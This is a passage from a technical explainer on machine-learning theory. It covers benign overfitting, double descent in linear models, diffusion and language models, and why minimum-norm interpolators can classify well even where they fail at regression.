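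The condition of Bartlett and colleagues also assumes that training minimizes the sum of squared coefficients, as plain gradient descent does in linear regression. Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, can instead produce the exact fit whose largest coefficient is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting can be benign for such fits too, without assuming Gaussian data. However, their guarantee requires v × m² ≪ n. With n = 1,000 examples and m = 1,000,000 weak directions, v would have to be far below one billionth, compared with one thousandth for the sum of squares.

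Their result for the sum of absolute values is negative. Earlier proofs that this norm allows benign overfitting relied on Gaussian features. If a coin toss instead sets each feature to one of two values, the excess error can grow at least as fast as σ² × log n. So results for Gaussian features, including exact formulas like the one above, need checking before anyone applies them to other data. For the sum of squares, Hastie and colleagues had already derived similar curves in 2019 under weaker assumptions about the features, in the limit of large n and p.

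### Ridge regularization and older theory

Ridge regression removes the peak by adding a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. The model then no longer fits the labels exactly. The penalty also keeps the matrix from being nearly singular, which limits how much it can magnify noise. Hastie and colleagues showed that with the best penalty, the risk curve loses its double descent shape.

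In the worked example with randomly chosen features, the best penalty lowers the risk at p = 40 from infinity to about 0.92. At p = 100 it lowers the risk only from 0.667 to about 0.664. So the peak comes from unregularized fitting near p = n, and tuning the penalty removes it. Adding weak features still reduces the risk after tuning, and once the model has all of them, an exact fit has only slightly higher risk than a tuned one. Belkin, Hsu and Xu point out that using every feature also avoids the need to choose a penalty precisely.

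Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent and benign overfitting never required a new theory. Some older bounds depend on how simple the trained model is, regardless of how many other models the method could have produced. One of them starts by giving every possible model a prior probability before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

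risk ≤ training error + √((log(1/prior) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A model that compresses to C bits can have a prior of about 2^(−C). If a network fits 50,000 images and compresses to 10,000 bits, its error rate on new images is at most about 26%, however many parameters it has. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, and attributes the second fall in error to larger networks compressing better after training.

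This is a good answer to the puzzle of networks that fit clean labels, but a much weaker one for networks that fit noisy labels. To fit labels flipped at rate ν, a model must encode which of them flipped, which takes at least 0.47 bits per label on average at ν = 0.1 and 0.72 bits at ν = 0.2. The bound then cannot fall below about 40% and 50% respectively, while the Bayes risks are 10% and 20%. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" for a model that can fit pure noise but predicts well on structured data. The bounds can account for that, but unlike the theorems of Bartlett and colleagues, they cannot show that a model which has fitted noisy labels is nearly optimal.

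### Double descent in current deep models

The peak still appears in deep networks with noisy labels. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. Test loss peaked near the width at which the networks could first fit the data. The peak largely disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled according to each network's fit to the data and a prior on its weights. With all labels random, the loss at one width near the peak was 8.659 for a single ordinary network and 2.303 for the average, the same as for a uniform guess among ten classes. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a fit near the threshold depends heavily on the particular noise in the sample.

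An exact fit does not guarantee a second descent. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks for a very long time on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three eventually fit the clean and the wrong labels about equally well. Only the largest network's test loss rose and then fell again, starting after about 7,000 passes through the data.

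In diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, the test loss falls after its peak but levels off above its earlier minimum. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found this in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* by training models with up to 240 million parameters on photographs of faces. Training pairs each image with many noise patterns, and the model that best removes all of them reproduces the training images. Larger models come closer to that solution. In a simplified version that the team solved exactly, the loss starts to rise when the number of features reaches the number of images, and it peaks when the number of features reaches the number of images times the number of noise patterns per image. Standard training uses about 2,000 patterns per image, which puts the peak far beyond the usual model sizes. Stopping training early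 removed the peak, and the largest models then did best.

Large language models usually finish pretraining well short of zero training error, and they also lack the capacity for an exact fit. To interpolate, a model would have to predict every next token (a word or word fragment) of its training text with certainty. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could store about 0.002 bits per token. Even a trillion parameters would allow only a quarter of a bit. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, estimate that about 3.4 bits per token of filtered web text would remain unpredictable even with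 unlimited computing power. Pretraining in a single pass also does not seem to need much protection against overfitting. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout, a standard safeguard that randomly disables parts of a network during training, made such models worse.

However, developers are running short of high-quality text and have begun to repeat some of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues reserved a tenth of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. The loss on new text peaked at an intermediate number, about 155 for a model with 344 million parameters. At that peak, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using 67% of the computing power. They also found this kind of peak in a linear regression with Gaussian features, noiseless labels and some duplicated examples, where the model sees only some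 of the features. Apart from the duplicates, this is the σ² = 0 case of Belkin, Hsu and Xu's model.

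## Why classification can succeed where regression fails

The minimum-norm model in the six-feature example outputs 0.5 at new inputs whose correct label is +1. This is a poor estimate of the label's value, but it has the right sign, which is all a classifier needs. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2021), Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, including Hsu and Belkin, studied how much this difference matters in linear models with far more features than training examples. They found that the loss function used for training often has no effect on the fitted model, but the one used for testing can determine whether the method appears to succeed or fail.

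### When every training point is a support vector

Practitioners usually train regression models with the squared loss and classifiers with the logistic loss, which penalizes wrong or low-confidence predictions. In an overparameterized linear model, gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, reaches the minimum-norm interpolator. On the logistic loss, it approaches the decision boundary of the support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier with the widest margin.

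The interpolator and the support vector machine (SVM) both have the smallest sum of squared coefficients that their constraints allow. With labels of +1 and −1, the interpolator's output must equal the label at every training point, while the SVM's output times the label only has to be at least 1. The points where this product is exactly 1 are the support vectors, so if every training point is a support vector, the two models are identical.

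The SVM and the interpolator can easily differ when there are few features. For instance, if two examples, both labeled +1, have features (1, 0) and (2, 1), the SVM has coefficients (1, 0) and outputs 1 and 2, so only the first example is a support vector. The interpolator must output 1 for both examples, so its coefficients are (1, −1), which have twice the sum of squares.

The proof that many features remove this difference uses the SVM's dual problem, which describes the model by one weight per training example instead of one coefficient per feature. The coefficient vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Let y be the list of labels, β the list of weights, and K the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. The SVM's weights maximize

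y·β − ½ β·Kβ

under the condition that no weight has the opposite sign to its label. Without that condition, the maximum is where Kβ = y, which is the equation for the interpolator. The two models therefore coincide if the solution of Kβ = y already has the right signs. In the example above, the solution is (3, −1), and the negative weight on a positive example violates the condition.

Now suppose there are p independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1. Every input has a squared length of about p, while the inner product of two different inputs is only about √p in size. K is then close to p times the identity matrix, and each weight is close to its label divided by p, which has the right sign. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that for labels fixed in advance, every point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

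p > 10n ln n + n − 1.

For 1,000 examples, this takes about 70,000 features.

### The exact threshold

In a follow-up paper, *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020), Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu found an equivalent test that is easier to analyze. The test fits the minimum-norm interpolator to all but one example, then multiplies its output at the left-out input by that example's label. Every point is a support vector exactly when this product is below 1 no matter which example is left out. In the two-example case, the model fitted to the first example alone outputs 2 at the second, so the test fails.

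The test also suggests how many features are needed for every training point to be a support vector. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the output at the missing input is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance n/p. The largest of n such values is about √(2 ln n × n/p), which is below 1 when p is above 2n ln n. In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved that 2n ln n is the exact threshold for equally weighted Gaussian features. As n grows, the probability that all points are support vectors tends to 1 above the threshold and to 0 below it. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 13,800 features.

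A number of features proportional to n is therefore not enough. Hsu and colleagues had already shown that with p = 2n and a large sample, there is at least a 10% chance that some point is not a support vector. Ardeshir and colleagues showed that this is nearly certain. They also ran simulations with up to 100 examples and six feature distributions, including coin tosses, and found the transition in the same place each time. They conjecture that an SVM that minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values needs far more features, possibly exponentially many in n.

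An approximate match requires a much smaller p. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon which implies that more than 99% of the training points are support vectors when p is ten times n. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) extends the leave-one-out test to kernel machines, and *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives conditions for data that form two clusters.

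These results undercut an older explanation of why SVMs predict well. Classical bounds limit an SVM's error by the fraction of training points that are support vectors, so they give no guarantee when every point is one. The results are also consistent with experiments by Hui and Belkin, cited by Muthukumar and colleagues, in which neural networks trained with the squared loss did better on most classification tasks than those trained with cross-entropy, the usual choice. But the theorems cover only linear models, so they cannot by themselves explain that finding.

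### Survival and contamination

To compare the two kinds of test error, suppose the right value for a new input is U, a single feature scaled to have variance 1. The label is the sign of U. The fitted model outputs

S × U + C × V,

where S, the survival, is the share of the true coefficient that the model keeps. The other term comes from all the features that have nothing to do with the answer. C, the contamination, is its standard deviation, and V is a standard normal variable independent of U.

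The model's error as an estimate of U is (1 − S)U − CV. Its average square is

squared error = (1 − S)² + C².

The sign is wrong when SU + CV and U have opposite signs, which happens when V/U is below −S/C. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows the Cauchy distribution, whose formula gives

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

A small squared error requires S near 1 and C near 0, while a small classification error only requires S to be much larger than C. With S = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, but the model gets the sign wrong on only about 3% of inputs. A model with S = 0.9 and C = 0.3 has a much smaller squared error, 0.10, but misclassifies about 10% of inputs.

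Fitting labels of +1 and −1 instead of the real values multiplies survival S by √(2/π), or about 0.80, in the limit. Flipping labels at rate ν multiplies S by a further 1 − 2ν, so the combined factor is about 0.48 at ν = 0.2. Neither factor changes the sign of the prediction, and if S/C grows without limit, the classification error still goes to zero.

### Three regimes in a two-level model

Muthukumar and colleagues calculated S and C in a model with two kinds of Gaussian features. The model has p = n^u features, with u above 1. Of these, n^r are favored, with r below 1, and the right answer depends only on favored features. Together the favored features account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance, so they stand out less as q grows.

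The unfavored features act like a ridge penalty and shrink the true coefficient. In a simplified version of the model with evenly spaced inputs, survival is

S = 1/(1 + n^(q + r − 1)).

This tends to 1 if q is below 1 − r and to 0 if q is above it. When survival tends to 0, the fit spreads the lost signal over very many unfavored features, and the contamination is only about √(n/p), or n^(−(u − 1)/2). S therefore shrinks more slowly than C as long as q is below 1 − r + (u − 1)/2. For u = 3/2 and r = 1/2, the limits are as follows.

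| q | Survival S | Ratio S/C | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the regression model ends up no better than always predicting zero, while the classifier becomes perfect on clean labels. The middle range widens as u increases, because more unfavored features dilute the contamination further.

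The SVM also succeeds here. The original theorem showed this for only part of the middle range, and only for u above 2. Hsu and colleagues later showed that the result holds if the total variance exceeds the largest single variance by much more than a factor of n log n and a milder condition is also met. In the two-level model, these conditions hold whenever q is above 1 − r, which is exactly where regression starts to fail.

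In a simulation with n = 529 and p = 12,167 (u = 3/2), Muthukumar and colleagues favored 23 features and varied q. The SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator had nearly the same classification error throughout, and every training point was a support vector once q reached about 0.7. In a second simulation, they increased n and p together, and the errors moved toward the predicted limits. This convergence can be very slow. At q = 0.6, S/C grows like n^0.15, so increasing it tenfold takes about 4.6 million times as many examples.

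### Why margins do not explain the difference

The traditional explanation for why an SVM classifies new data well is its wide margin. Muthukumar and colleagues tested this explanation on two kinds of data, each with 32 training examples, by adding features while every training point remained a support vector. In the first kind, the features were independent with equal variances, and only one determined the label. Test error rose as the useless features accumulated. In the second, every feature was a noisy copy of the same underlying number, and test error fell because the model could average the copies.

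The margin grew in both cases because it is 1 divided by the norm of the coefficients, and that norm shrinks as features are added. Margin growth therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

A standard margin bound did no better. It was always above 1, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Its main term is 4/n times the overall size of the training inputs, divided by the margin. For equally weighted features, the size of the inputs is about √(np) and the margin is about √(p/n), so the term stays near 4 regardless of the number of features. Muthukumar and colleagues leave open whether some other notion of margin could work.

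### How far the result extends

In the two-level model, regression fails only because of shrinkage. The regression model trains on noiseless real values, and there are always enough unfavored features to absorb noise harmlessly. The classifier, by contrast, may train on flipped labels. Restricting the signal to favored features is a more serious limitation than assuming Gaussian features, because a signal in the unfavored ones would almost vanish. Muthukumar and colleagues say that their argument extends to other independent features, but not to kernels, whose features can depend on one another in complicated ways.

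Shrinkage of this kind is easy to correct with some regression data. Multiplying the outputs of the model with S = 0.1 and C = 0.01 by ten gives S = 1 and C = 0.1, which cuts the squared error from 0.81 to 0.01. For signals that depend on t features, LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar proved in *Task Shift* (2025) that a minimum-norm classifier fitted only to signs cannot predict the real values unless the signal happens to have one particular strength. However, the classifier's t largest coefficients identify the relevant features. Refitting those coefficients on m noisy regression examples reduces the squared error to the order of t/m. This can work even when the original classifier predicts badly.

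Classification may also lose its advantage in some settings. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) studies two clusters of points, one for each class, with some labels flipped. When the cluster centers are very far apart, the paper's guarantee for classification requires the same conditions on the variances as Bartlett and colleagues' theorem for regression, and moving the clusters farther apart does not improve the guarantee. Without a matching bound in the other direction, this does not prove that classification fails whenever regression does.

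In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) proved that SVMs can overfit benignly for a much wider range of data distributions than earlier theorems covered, including when labels are noisy. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends these guarantees to models that add a constant to their output, as most practical classifiers do. The constant generally makes the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, but it leaves the threshold unchanged when the noise in the inputs is the same in every direction.

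### More than two classes

With k classes, a linear model can compute one score per class and choose the highest. Only about one in k training examples is positive for any given class. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, showed that this scarcity divides survival by k but contamination only by √k. Going from two classes to 100 therefore reduces S/C by a factor of roughly seven. Increasing the training set in proportion to k offsets this reduction if the features stay the same.

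They also conjectured how fast the number of classes k can grow with n before the method breaks down. Wu and Sahai (2023) proved a corrected version of the conjecture in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*. If k grows like n^t, the error tends to 0 when t is below both 1 − r and u + 1 − 2 max(1, q + r), and to 100% when t is above either. With u = 3/2, r = 1/2 and q = 0.6, regression fails, but classification still succeeds when t is below 0.3.

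Wu and Sahai found, however, that interpolation can be a poor choice even where regression works. A simpler classifier scores each class by the average of its training examples, without fitting the labels. For u = 1.2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this classifier works for any t below 0.5, while the interpolator fails once t exceeds 0.2. As in Ranade and Sahai's example, an exact fit limits survival because it keeps the scores from overshooting the training labels.

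### Do most exact fits predict well?

All these results concern the exact fit with the smallest norm. That choice would hardly matter if most other exact fits predicted equally well. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied this question for linear classifiers, using data from a pair of Gaussian clusters and from a logistic model with Gaussian features. They count a classifier as an interpolator if it puts every training point on the correct side of its boundary, a weaker requirement than matching each label's value.

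They proved that when n is a small enough fraction of p, all but an exponentially small share of these classifiers have almost the same test error. Gradient descent does better. In simulations with 3,000 features, gradient descent on the logistic loss and a method that maximizes the average margin both came closer to the true direction than a typical interpolator at every sample size tested. Interpolators this good are therefore exceedingly rare, and the training method accounts for the improvement.

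This contradicts a 2021 claim by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney that good classifiers are abundant among interpolators. Chen and El Alaoui traced the disagreement to an assumption in the earlier analysis that holds only if the distance between the clusters grows with the number of features. At a fixed distance, good interpolators are rare when there are few examples per feature, and the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as examples are added.

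A classifier can also beat the typical interpolator in this setting and still perform poorly. With one example per 100 features and the cluster distance used in the simulations, even the best possible estimate of the true direction misclassifies about 46% of new inputs, compared with 16% for the true direction itself. All the features have equal variance, so there are no high-variance features to help preserve the signal.

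The answer may differ for neural networks. Chen and El Alaoui cite a 2024 result about a network chosen at random from all those that fit training data in which some labels have been flipped. The network predicts well, however many weights it has, if the sample is large enough and the clean labels were generated by a small enough network.
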